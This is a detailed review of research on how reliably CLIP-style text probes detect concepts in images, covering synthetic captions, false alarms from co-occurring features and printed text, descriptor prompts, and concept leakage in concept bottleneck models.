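Synthetic captions reflect the habits and mistakes of the model that writes them. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text comes from GPT-4, which was prompted to mention counts and relative positions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 6.0% of LLaVA-1.5's training texts correctly express number, compared with 10.4% of COCO's human captions, because many of the counts were wrong. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised its accuracy on the counting test from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning it on the same number of ordinary examples raised accuracy to 50.7%.

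Wu and colleagues changed the pictures as well as the captions. They used a language model to invent attributes for objects in web images, such as "red" or "blue" for a boat, and an image generator to repaint the objects to match. CLIP models fine-tuned on these new images and captions got better at matching attributes and relations to objects as the amount of data grew. Models fine-tuned on the original images and captions did not.

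*Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that those captions often don't match their images. Both *Know "No" Better* and *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) propose generating accurate negated captions for fine-tuning. The second paper's dataset, which has about 30 million captions in one version, uses varied sentence patterns because an earlier model trained on a single pattern handled others poorly. *Not Just What's There* warns that fine-tuning the text encoder can damage what CLIP already does well, and adds a separate module for negation instead.

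Benchmarks may exaggerate such improvements. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports that accuracy on synthetic scenes fell steadily across nine CLIP models as more of the attribute-object combinations were new to them. In ARO, a benchmark used by Wu and colleagues and by Koishigarina and colleagues, 79.8% of the correct captions about attributes overlap with combinations in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the swapped ones. A model fine-tuned on COCO can therefore often choose the right caption because its combination is familiar. Koishigarina and colleagues' correction raised accuracy on this part of ARO from 63% to 69% when trained on COCO and to 68% when trained on a different collection of web images, so COCO explains little of that gain. Familiar combinations could still explain much of it, since red apples are more common than blue ones in most collections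 of photographs.

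## High scores for concepts that are not in the image

Concepts that usually appear together can also cause false alarms. Herring gulls have black wingtips, so a picture of a herring gull is evidence that the bird has black wingtips even when its wings are out of frame. A probe that relies on this evidence will give the picture a high score for black wingtips that it doesn't show.

### Missing parts of familiar things

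Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP for this error in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each test used three sets of pictures and one part of an animal or object, such as the tail of a tiger cat, the dial of a clock or the pointed arch of a Gothic building. For black wingtips, the sets were herring gulls with the wingtips visible, herring gulls with the wingtips not visible, and worm-eating warblers, which never have them. The researchers ran nine or ten tests on each of three datasets: MonumAI (monuments in four architectural styles), CUB (200 species of birds) and ImageNet. The table gives the average score for the part's name, which is the cosine multiplied by 100.

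| Dataset | Class with the part visible | Same class, part absent | Another class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often the pictures without the part outscored pictures of the same class with it. Guessing would give 0.50.

The first two columns of scores differ only in whether the part is present, and the second and third differ only in class. The average score without the part was 0.07 lower on MonumAI and 0.17 lower on ImageNet, but 0.03 higher on CUB. Changing the class lowered it by 1.38, 4.36 and 2.88, respectively. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the class. If the probes responded to the parts themselves, the second column would resemble the third, since the part is absent from both, but it resembles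 the first. An ordinary presence test would not reveal this if it compared gulls that have black wingtips with warblers that don't, because both the part and the class would differ.

The test may hide a weak response to the parts. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the pictures without the part include more close-ups, which tend to score higher. For example, a cat's tail is often missing because its face fills the frame. On CUB, an automatic detector located the parts, and any errors would bring the first two averages closer together. But ordinary photo collections also contain close-ups, so a user would get the same false alarms.

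Multimodal language models may do better when asked directly. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested one by asking whether each of 108 COCO photographs contained an object that was absent from it, and the model wrongly answered yes for 7%. When asked for a one-sentence caption instead, it never mentioned the absent object. This is an easier test, though, because the missing object didn't have to be part of anything in the photograph.

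### Tracing a score to places in the picture

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to repair the scores by finding out where in the picture they come from. In each layer of CLIP's image encoder, several components called attention heads gather information from the picture's patches into a summary vector, which becomes the image embedding. The heads' contributions add up, so the score for a text probe $\mathbf{t}$ is also a sum:

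$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}A_{l,h,i}+\varepsilon$$

Here $A_{l,h,i}$ is the amount that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the score from patch $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything that reaches the embedding by another route. For a single head, these amounts form a rough map of the image.

Their method, CHILI, assumes that some heads respond to the named thing and others to surroundings that suggest it. It first smooths each map to remove isolated extreme values, because image encoders often use a few patches to store information about the whole picture. It then compares the maps with outlines of the concepts in training pictures and gives each head a weight:

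$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\right]$$

IoU is the area shared by the outline and the brighter part of the map, divided by the total area the two cover. $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight rises with the overlap. CHILI multiplies each smoothed map by its head's weight, adds up the results, and discards the remainder as context.

CHILI helped only a little. The AUROC for telling pictures with the part from pictures of the same class without it rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Even on ImageNet, a picture with the part outscored one without it only about 60% of the time. An earlier method that corrects selected heads did almost as well on CUB, with 0.532. CHILI also needs outlined examples, so it lacks the main convenience of text probes. It lowered the accuracy of classifiers that use the scores as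 inputs by less than one percentage point.

The maps were more useful for locating concepts than for detecting them. On ImageNet, the uncorrected maps classified 70.9% of pixels correctly as belonging to a concept or not, and CHILI raised this to 71.8%. But the sum of each uncorrected map was no better than guessing at predicting whether a part was in the image. One likely reason is that CHILI gives each head a single weight that stays the same for every image. If a head usually responds to tails and the image has no tail, its responses to other areas still count in full.

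A good map is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects its concept. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports that, for one species of bird, the score for "a blue gray body" came mainly from the bird, while "a red face" had almost no response anywhere. But the first description fits the species and the second doesn't, so a probe that recognised only the species could produce the same result.

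### Four kinds of false alarm

Kazmierczak and colleagues chose their parts in advance. The researchers behind *From What to How* instead searched for whatever caused false alarms when they used ImageNet's category names as text probes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's internal image vectors and estimated how much each of its features contributed to a score $y$:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

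A feature's contribution to the score is its activity $a_j$ multiplied by how fast the score changes with that activity, which approximates how far the score would fall if the feature were switched off. For each category, they recorded every feature's usual contribution in pictures of that category. They then took pictures from other categories that scored high for it and flagged features that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual.

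After inspecting the flagged features by hand, they counted 232 failures of four kinds:

- Compound nouns (78), such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match only part of the name.
- Ambiguous words (76), such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.
- Spurious visual associations (57), where the picture contains something that often accompanies the named object.
- Writing in the image (21), where the picture contains text that matches the name.

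They then compared how well text probes and linear classifiers trained on image embeddings separated true examples from these false alarms. The text probes resisted spurious associations better but did much worse with ambiguous names and writing. Larger CLIP models did better overall.

Both results make sense, because a classifier that learns "crane" from photographs of birds never encounters the word's other meaning. But it also learns whatever else those photographs have in common. For example, the researchers trained a classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a medical CLIP model, and it learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After the researchers retrained it on embeddings with random amounts of redness added,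 adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points instead of 21.

The sizes of these differences are uncertain because of how the researchers chose the test cases. They searched for pictures that fooled text probes but not for ones that fooled the image-trained classifiers, which puts text probes at a disadvantage. However, earlier researchers had found 50 of the spurious associations in ImageNet, which the image-trained classifiers learned from, so that part of the test may have favoured text probes.

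Better wording fixed some of the failures. The next table shows the change in AUROC for separating true examples from false alarms when the researchers averaged over three templates, used ImageNet's full category names instead of shortened ones, or did both. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Kind of failure | Templates | Full names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
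| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious associations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Full names reduce ambiguity because they add synonyms that fit only one meaning. The researchers suggest that longer phrases reduce the effect of writing in the image because a short written word matches less of the phrase. Neither change affected spurious associations. If a probe for zebras responds to grass, a clearer name for zebras is unlikely to help.

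### Writing in the picture

Text in a picture can override everything else in it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat with the word "Goose" printed over it, which CLIP classifies as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack when it is deliberate, but shop signs and watermarks could mislead a probe in the same way.

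The image embedding contains enough information to recognise the writing. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the name of a wrong category on ImageNet pictures and trained linear probes on the summary vector at every layer of five CLIP models. At the final layer, the probes identified the printed category with more than 99% accuracy in every model. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the writing appeared suddenly in the second half.

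A few attention heads are responsible for this jump. To find them, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time, keeping each change only if it made the model harder to mislead without reducing its ordinary accuracy by more than a set amount. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 points on 100 ImageNet categories, and lowered accuracy on the original pictures by less than one point. When they left the heads on but moved their attention away from the image patches, the text had a weaker effect, and moving the attention back strengthened it.

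Liu and colleagues found such heads without using category labels. They trained a sparse dictionary of features for each head and looked at the pictures that activated each feature. Features for objects were active on pictures that looked alike, while features for writing were active on pictures that had little in common except similar words. Damping the heads dominated by writing features improved accuracy on misleading pictures by up to 46.9% and lowered it on ordinary ones by up to 1%. They reduced this loss by damping a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

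Damping is suitable for searching a photo collection for geese, but less so for finding out what an existing model represents, because switching off some of its heads creates a different model. The original model represents both the bird and the written word, and a text probe for "goose" responds to both.

### Giving an ambiguous name a context

Adding a broad category is a simple way to clarify an ambiguous name. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, asked GPT-3 what the categories in a dataset had in common and added the answer to each label's phrase, as in "A photo of a breed: a boxer". On satellite images, some of which have vague labels such as "Industrial", adding "land use" raised CLIP's accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. On photographs of food, adding "food" raised it from 82.6% to 84.7%.

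The added word's meaning did not always explain its effect on accuracy. When Roth and colleagues swapped the category words between datasets, accuracy generally fell, but CLIP recognised bird species slightly better with "food" (52.5%) or "land use" (52.6%) than with "bird" (52.2%).

In *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to choose the picture that matched an ambiguous word. Precise phrases worked well, but extra context from dictionary definitions or translations tended to make the meaning less specific.

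### Whether descriptive words do any work

Many text probes describe what something looks like. In one popular method, a language model lists the visible features of each category, and CLIP's scores for phrases such as "a waffle, which has a round shape" are averaged. This improves classification, which seems to show that CLIP recognises the features.

Roth and colleagues tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud". They averaged 30 such phrases per category and compared the results on eight benchmarks.

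| Added to the category name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| Descriptions written by GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different category | 55.03% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from averaging over many phrases that contain the same name. Adding random noise directly to the text vectors did not help, so the phrases have to differ in their words. Scoring each category by its best-matching description lowered accuracy over eleven benchmarks from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% for category names alone. This method should also have worked if CLIP made good use of the descriptions.

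The descriptions still have some effect, since wrong ones reduced accuracy on some datasets. Swapping descriptions between categories lowered accuracy on satellite images from 43.3% to 33.6%, but made no difference for bird species (52.5% both times). Descriptions also raised average accuracy by 0.7 points when Roth and colleagues combined them with random words and broad categories.

A year later, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, examined which descriptions contrastive models respond to most strongly. They trained a language model to write descriptions of each category whose embeddings were closer to those of the category's pictures. They did this for seven contrastive models and six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, these descriptions worked better for classifying pictures than the standard 80 templates.

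Many of the successful descriptions gave no information about the category beyond its name, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name. In 26 of the 33 cases, such phrases produced nearly all the improvement or were enough by themselves for a considerable improvement. Averaging alone explains this less convincingly, because the standard templates are also averaged. Such wording may be common in web captions. Adding "Click to enlarge" to an ordinary phrase raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%, but slightly lowered CLIP's.

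Even informative descriptions often did not mention appearance. In 15 of the 19 cases where informative descriptions improved accuracy, non-visual ones such as "The bobolink is a North American bird" contributed substantially. CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 73.5% with non-visual descriptions, 66.9% with visual ones and 63.3% with the standard templates. ChatGPT sorted the descriptions into these groups, and its labels matched the researchers' on 86% to 88% of a sample, so the counts are approximate. Some non-visual facts may also correlate with something visible, as a bird's habitat does with the background of its photographs. The description would then improve accuracy by matching the background.

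In both studies, the descriptions usually came with the category's name, which makes it hard to tell what the other words contribute. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the name and compared a language model's descriptions with descriptions assigned to categories at random. They also tested a third set, using labelled pictures to choose the descriptions that best separated each category from similar ones.

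| Descriptions without the category name | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 0.08% | 0.43% | 1.01% |
| Written for the category by a language model | 11.65% | 3.47% | 3.19% |
| Selected using labelled pictures | 50.10% | 41.53% | 51.52% |

The language model's descriptions did better than random ones, so their meaning has some effect, but they scored far too low to replace the name. The last row overstates what the selected descriptions achieved, because their method first used the category names to narrow the choice to three candidates. CLIP's first choice on ImageNet was right 61.9% of the time, so picking one of the three candidates at random would give at least 20.6%. The random descriptions scored 0.08%, about what guessing among all 1,000 categories would give, which suggests that they were tested without such a shortlist.

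When Ma and colleagues put the category name back in a single phrase and gave it the best possible weight, the language model's descriptions added only 0.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet and on birds. Five selected descriptions per category added 0.7 points on ImageNet, 2.1 on birds and 9 on satellite images. On flowers, selected descriptions raised accuracy from 62.8% to 66.4%, but selecting from a pool labelled "random" raised it to 66.1%. Much of the gain on flowers may come from fitting phrases to labelled pictures, regardless of what the phrases mean. The same explanation doesn't fit satellite images, where the random pool gave no improvement.

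*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) attributes its improvements to choosing the most informative descriptions, since adding other descriptions did not help as much. *MADS* (2025) reports that methods that add descriptions to category names rely heavily on what the model has already learned about the names.

These experiments measure whether descriptions identify a category, not whether a probe detects the feature described. Testing whether a probe detects yellow bellies requires pictures of the same species with and without the belly in view, as in Kazmierczak and colleagues' experiment.

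## Concept leakage in classifiers built on text-defined concepts

Errors in text-probe scores matter more when a classifier has no other information. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might score "black wings", "hooked bill" and a hundred other features, multiply each score by a weight for each species, add up the products and choose the species with the highest total. The products also serve as an explanation, since they show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. If the model has missed a hooked bill, users can correct that score and run the prediction again.

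Both uses assume that the score for "black wings" contains only information about black wings. Concept leakage occurs when the score also contains other information, often about the class. The classifier can then be accurate for reasons that its explanation leaves out.

### Replacing human labels with text probes

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, they trained them on images with a human label for every concept. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, has 112 such labels for each of its 11,788 images, but few other datasets have similar labels. Researchers therefore turned to models that connect images with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. The simplest, LaBo, gives the classifier the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding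 of each concept's phrase. The label-free concept bottleneck model trains another network to reproduce such similarities, so that users don't have to run CLIP on new images. VLG-CBM learns from the yes-or-no labels of Grounding DINO, an object detector prompted with text.

Cosine similarities are poor inputs for a concept bottleneck. The tests on absent parts by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues showed that the score for a part can reveal the class even when the part is out of frame.

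### How an irrelevant concept can reveal the class

Suppose a concept bottleneck model must distinguish crows from robins using a single concept, "has a beak". Both have beaks, so the true value is always 1 and the concept is useless for the task. But the model's scores are continuous, and crows happen to score slightly higher. The classifier computes 20 times the score minus 18 and predicts "crow" if the result is positive.

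| Picture | True value | Score for "has a beak" | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crow | 1 | 0.96 | +1.2 | Crow |
| Second crow | 1 | 0.93 | +0.6 | Crow |
| First robin | 1 | 0.87 | −0.6 | Robin |
| Second robin | 1 | 0.84 | −1.2 | Robin |

All four concept scores are close to 1, as they should be, and every prediction is right, but the explanation for the first picture is that the bird is a crow because it has a beak. If a user corrects all four scores to their true value, every result becomes +2, so the model calls both robins crows and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The beak explanation is obviously absurd, but few people would question it if the concept were "glossy feathers".

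The idea of concept leakage goes back to two 2021 papers, summarised in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the parts of the input that influenced each concept's score and found that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a classifier can use continuous concept scores to recover information about the class or other concepts. They also found weaker leakage with hard concept values, which can only be 0 or 1, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). A model could leak information through hard values by giving robins a 0 for "has a beak", but anyone who checked the concepts would see the error.

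### Concepts made of random letters

Leakage can be so strong that a classifier's accuracy hardly depends on what its concepts mean. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built some bottlenecks for 100 ImageNet categories from random strings such as "yeoxs", and others from Roman law terms. Both kinds classified more than 85% of the images correctly.

The reason is simple algebra. In these models the concept scores are a matrix $W_c$ times the image embedding $\mathbf{x}$, and the class totals are another matrix $W_f$ times the scores:

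$$W_f(W_c\,\mathbf{x})=(W_f W_c)\,\mathbf{x}=W\mathbf{x}$$

This is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. If the concepts supply at least as many independent directions as the embedding has dimensions, training can reach any $W$ through a suitable $W_f$, whatever the concepts are called. With fewer concepts, the bottleneck loses some information. Debole and colleagues suspect that large vocabularies, which can contain up to ten thousand concepts, improve accuracy partly because they preserve more information about the class, even when the concepts are meaningless.

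Tapli and colleagues inserted a nonlinear step, which sets negative numbers to zero, between the embedding and the concept scores, so the two matrices no longer collapse into one. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%. Since guessing would give 1%, their conclusion that predictions now genuinely pass through the concepts is too strong.

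The nonlinear step also lowers accuracy. A linear classifier on the same embeddings reached 91.3%, compared with 82.3% for the nonlinear bottleneck. Training the bottleneck to imitate the linear classifier raised the bottleneck's accuracy to the 85.5% above. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the linear classifier reached 47.3%, the original bottleneck 33.6% and the imitating bottleneck 35.4%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether the concept scores of the imitating models contain hidden class information.

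### Measuring leakage

One measure compares a model with the best possible classifier that sees only the true concept values. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

$$\Lambda=\max(\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{true concepts}},\,0)$$

For the crows and robins, the true concept values allow at most 50% accuracy, so the leakage is 50 points. Another dataset contains pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". Its true values allow at most 60% accuracy, because a shirt and a pullover, for example, are both tops. An ordinary bottleneck with continuous scores reached 91.2%, so its leakage was 31 points. The measure cannot detect leakage if the true concepts already determine the class, because the ceiling is then 100%.

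Debole and colleagues look at the concepts that should be least useful. They rank all $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the true values and the other using the model's scores. Both receive an F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. If the model's scores work better than the true values, they must contain something extra. The researchers repeat this for every $\ell$ and average the positive gaps:

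$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\!\left(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\right)$$

Here $Z$ is one minus the average F1 of the true values, so the largest possible result is 1.

Information theory gives a more general measure. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as what the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ reveal about the class $y$ to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

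$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the class. In the example with equal numbers of crows and robins, the true value of "has a beak" leaves one bit of uncertainty and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. For real models, the researchers estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets of values. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true leakage, but they also depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which true leakage cannot be. Like the accuracy ceiling, this measure is always zero when the true concepts determine the class.

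Shuffling the concept labels avoids that limitation. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, moves each training picture's whole set of concept labels to another picture chosen at random and retrains the model. This preserves the labels' frequencies and correlations but removes their relation to the pictures. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. Park also tests trained models by setting every concept to its labelled value, as in the beak example. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using something other than the labelled values.

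### Concepts supplied by foundation models

Debole and colleagues used their measure to compare human concept labels with labels and scores from foundation models (large models trained on broad data). The tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3D), predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes (CelebA), and identify the 200 species in CUB. For each task, all the models used the same human-chosen list of concepts. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class, followed by the leakage.

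| Source of the concepts | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.10 |
| CLIP cosines used directly (LaBo) | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.01 |
| Network trained on CLIP cosines (label-free) | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO labels (VLG-CBM) | 0.52, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.02 |
| Answers from LLaVA, a multimodal language model | 0.54, 0.14 | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.66, 0.02 |

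The problem is clearest in the label-free model on Shapes3D. It found the object almost as well as the model with human labels, but its concept scores were far worse, with an average AUROC of 0.31 against 0.99. Many of the reported AUROCs are below 0.5, ordinarily worse than guessing, so it is safer to use these figures to compare models than to treat them as absolute accuracies.

Human labels do not prevent leakage. The human-labelled model leaked on all three tasks, and on CelebA it leaked as much as LaBo did. Training on yes-or-no labels does not prevent leakage either. The model trained on LLaVA's answers leaked almost as much as possible on CelebA, because its classifier still received continuous scores.

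The low figures for CUB are harder to interpret. As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, the usual version of CUB gives each species its own fixed set of concept labels. When the classifiers receive many concepts, the true labels identify the species so well that the model's scores can hardly improve on them. Leakage can therefore show up only when the classifiers receive few concepts, and in that range only the model with human labels leaked. The fixed labels also mean that a gull can be labelled as having black wingtips even when its wings are out of frame, so a probe that only recognises the species is scored as if it had detected the feature.

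Foundation models differed greatly in how well their concept labels matched the human ones. On CUB, Grounding DINO's labels had an averaged precision of 97%, compared with 53% for CLIP's. On the artificial scenes, CLIP was the most precise of the three models at only 32%, probably because such images are unlike its training data. Different bottlenecks also mixed up different concepts. For example, the LLaVA version mixed "goatee" and "wearing lipstick", which both correlate with the gender it had to predict, with other attributes.

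### A label-free model and a latent-class model

In November 2026, Park compared a label-free bottleneck with a design that passes only hard concept values to the classifier. In his latent-class model, each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts. The concepts are independent within a group, but knowing one concept's value changes the probabilities of the groups and therefore of the other concepts.

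For example, suppose a bird is equally likely to belong to a group of black birds or a group of brown ones. Black wings have a probability of 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, and a black throat has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is therefore 0.5. If a user confirms that the wings are black, the probability of the first group rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. On CUB, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a hard bottleneck that treats the concepts as independent.

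All the models in the leakage tests used embeddings from an unchanged CLIP encoder, and CLIP also supplied the concept labels. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 892 concepts, where guessing would give 1%.

| Model | Original concept labels | Shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Hard, independent concepts | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Latent-class | 65.5% | 1.0% |

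Shuffling had no meaningful effect on the label-free model, presumably because 892 arbitrary directions preserve most of the information in an embedding, as in the experiments with random strings. A fourth model, which represents correlations between concepts with continuous variables, scored 5.0% after shuffling. Fifty random concept corrections also affected the models differently, lowering the label-free model's accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2% and raising the latent-class model's from 65.5% to 67.5%.

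The shuffled result exaggerates how badly the label-free method would behave in practice. The method normally discards concepts that the network cannot reproduce accurately, but Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed all the shuffled concepts. The test therefore shows that the classifier can work without meaningful concepts, but not how much a normally trained model does so. The corrections are separate evidence of leakage because they used a model trained on the original labels.

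The hard bottleneck with independent concepts also fell to 1.0%, so the hard values stop the leak, while the latent classes recover the accuracy lost by using hard values. But a model can pass these tests and still give false explanations. If CLIP labels every picture of a tiger cat as containing a tail, then "tail" reveals the class without any leakage beyond the labels. The tests would not detect this error, and a user looking at a close-up of a cat's face would be told that the picture contains a tail.

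### What the repairs cost

In Park's main experiments, which used human or CLIP labels and an image encoder trained for the task, hard values lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. The latent-class model exceeded the original accuracy on all three, with 72.4%, 71.5% and 40.0%. In the tests with CLIP embeddings, however, when only 3% of the concept labels were available, the label-free model was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the latent-class model before any corrections, at 62.3% against 59.2%.

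The disadvantage is much larger when the concepts leave out something the task needs. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested several designs on the clothing pictures, once with the eight broad concepts and once with three more that completed the list. In their own method, the designer draws a graph of which concepts can influence which classes, and the network sets all other connections to zero. For example, "tops" can affect the total for T-shirts, but "shoes" cannot.

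| Model | Eight concepts | Complete concepts | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with true concepts | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous scores | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Hard values predicted in sequence | 52.3% | 90.7% | 67.0% |
| Hard values with learned correlations | 57.7% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| Restricted paths | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% |
| Restricted paths and a side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% |

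The repairs barely reduced the clothing models' accuracy when the list of concepts was complete. With eight concepts, accuracy fell by more than 30 points, but nearly all of the lost accuracy had come from information that the concepts did not contain, and the predictions could not match the explanation while the models used that information.

Restricting the paths from concepts to classes removed all the measured leakage, even though the scores remained continuous. With only the restrictions among concepts, leakage was still 30 points. Making the scores of competing concepts sum to 1 reduced this to about 8. But a permitted path can still leak in principle. Crows and robins both have beaks, so a graph could connect "has a beak" to both classes, and the classifier in the example would work exactly as before.

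Another approach keeps the overlap between CLIP's concept scores and groups concepts whose scores rise and fall together. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) gives the example of "hair", "muzzle" and "tail", whose scores are strongly correlated in pictures of cats, dogs and cars. Each group's value is a weighted sum of the individual scores and the minimum and maximum of each pair of scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model learns the groups during training. Explanations then refer to a group, such as ear, muzzle and torso, which is less precise than naming a single concept but stays within what the data can support.

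Among methods that had to compress the concepts into eight values, CHOQOLATE ranked first for accuracy on two of four datasets and second on the other two. On CUB, which has 200 species, it reached 34.2% and the best rival 35.8%, so such a small bottleneck is unsuitable for fine distinctions. The comparison doesn't separate the accuracy lost to grouping from the accuracy lost to having only eight values. Grouping also doesn't remove information about the class, so a group's continuous value could leak it just as a single score does.

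### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a fault, because concept lists are usually incomplete. Reptiles are hard to recognise from a list without "scales", and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. The eight clothing concepts are a good example of an incomplete list. He also points out that label-free bottlenecks are usually still less accurate than ordinary networks, but this is weaker evidence for incomplete lists, because inaccurate scores for the right concepts would also reduce accuracy.

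He then assumes, citing user studies, that people will not sacrifice much accuracy for interpretability. This is reasonable when the goal is prediction, but less so when someone builds a bottleneck to find out what a decision depends on, since a false explanation defeats that purpose even if the prediction is accurate.

If the list of concepts is incomplete and accuracy matters, the model needs information outside the concepts. This information can go through a side channel, a set of additional, unnamed numbers passed straight to the classifier, instead of through the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage and Kalampalikis and colleagues do not, so part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means.

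The more substantial proposal is to distinguish harmful leakage from "benign" leakage. Leakage is benign if each concept's representation divides into a part for the concept and a remainder, and two conditions hold. First, the remainders must supply the class information that the concepts omit. Second, any information a concept provides about the class must be in its own part, so that a user can correct the concept without changing the rest. The beak scores fail because each is a single number, so correcting it also erases the hidden information about the species.

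To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after setting every concept to its true value. He tested this on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, using a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage, and detected the concepts almost equally well (an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939). Correcting its concepts improved its predictions. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same as in the bottleneck without leakage, compared with 2.0 when the model was trained without the penalty. Two bottlenecks without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5.

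These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They are weaker evidence that the explanation remains faithful. The five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed numbers, each of which may have a small weight. The difference in accuracy means that the leaky model was right and the other model wrong on at least a quarter of the test pictures. For most of those pictures, the 22 concepts probably don't fully explain the leaky model's prediction.

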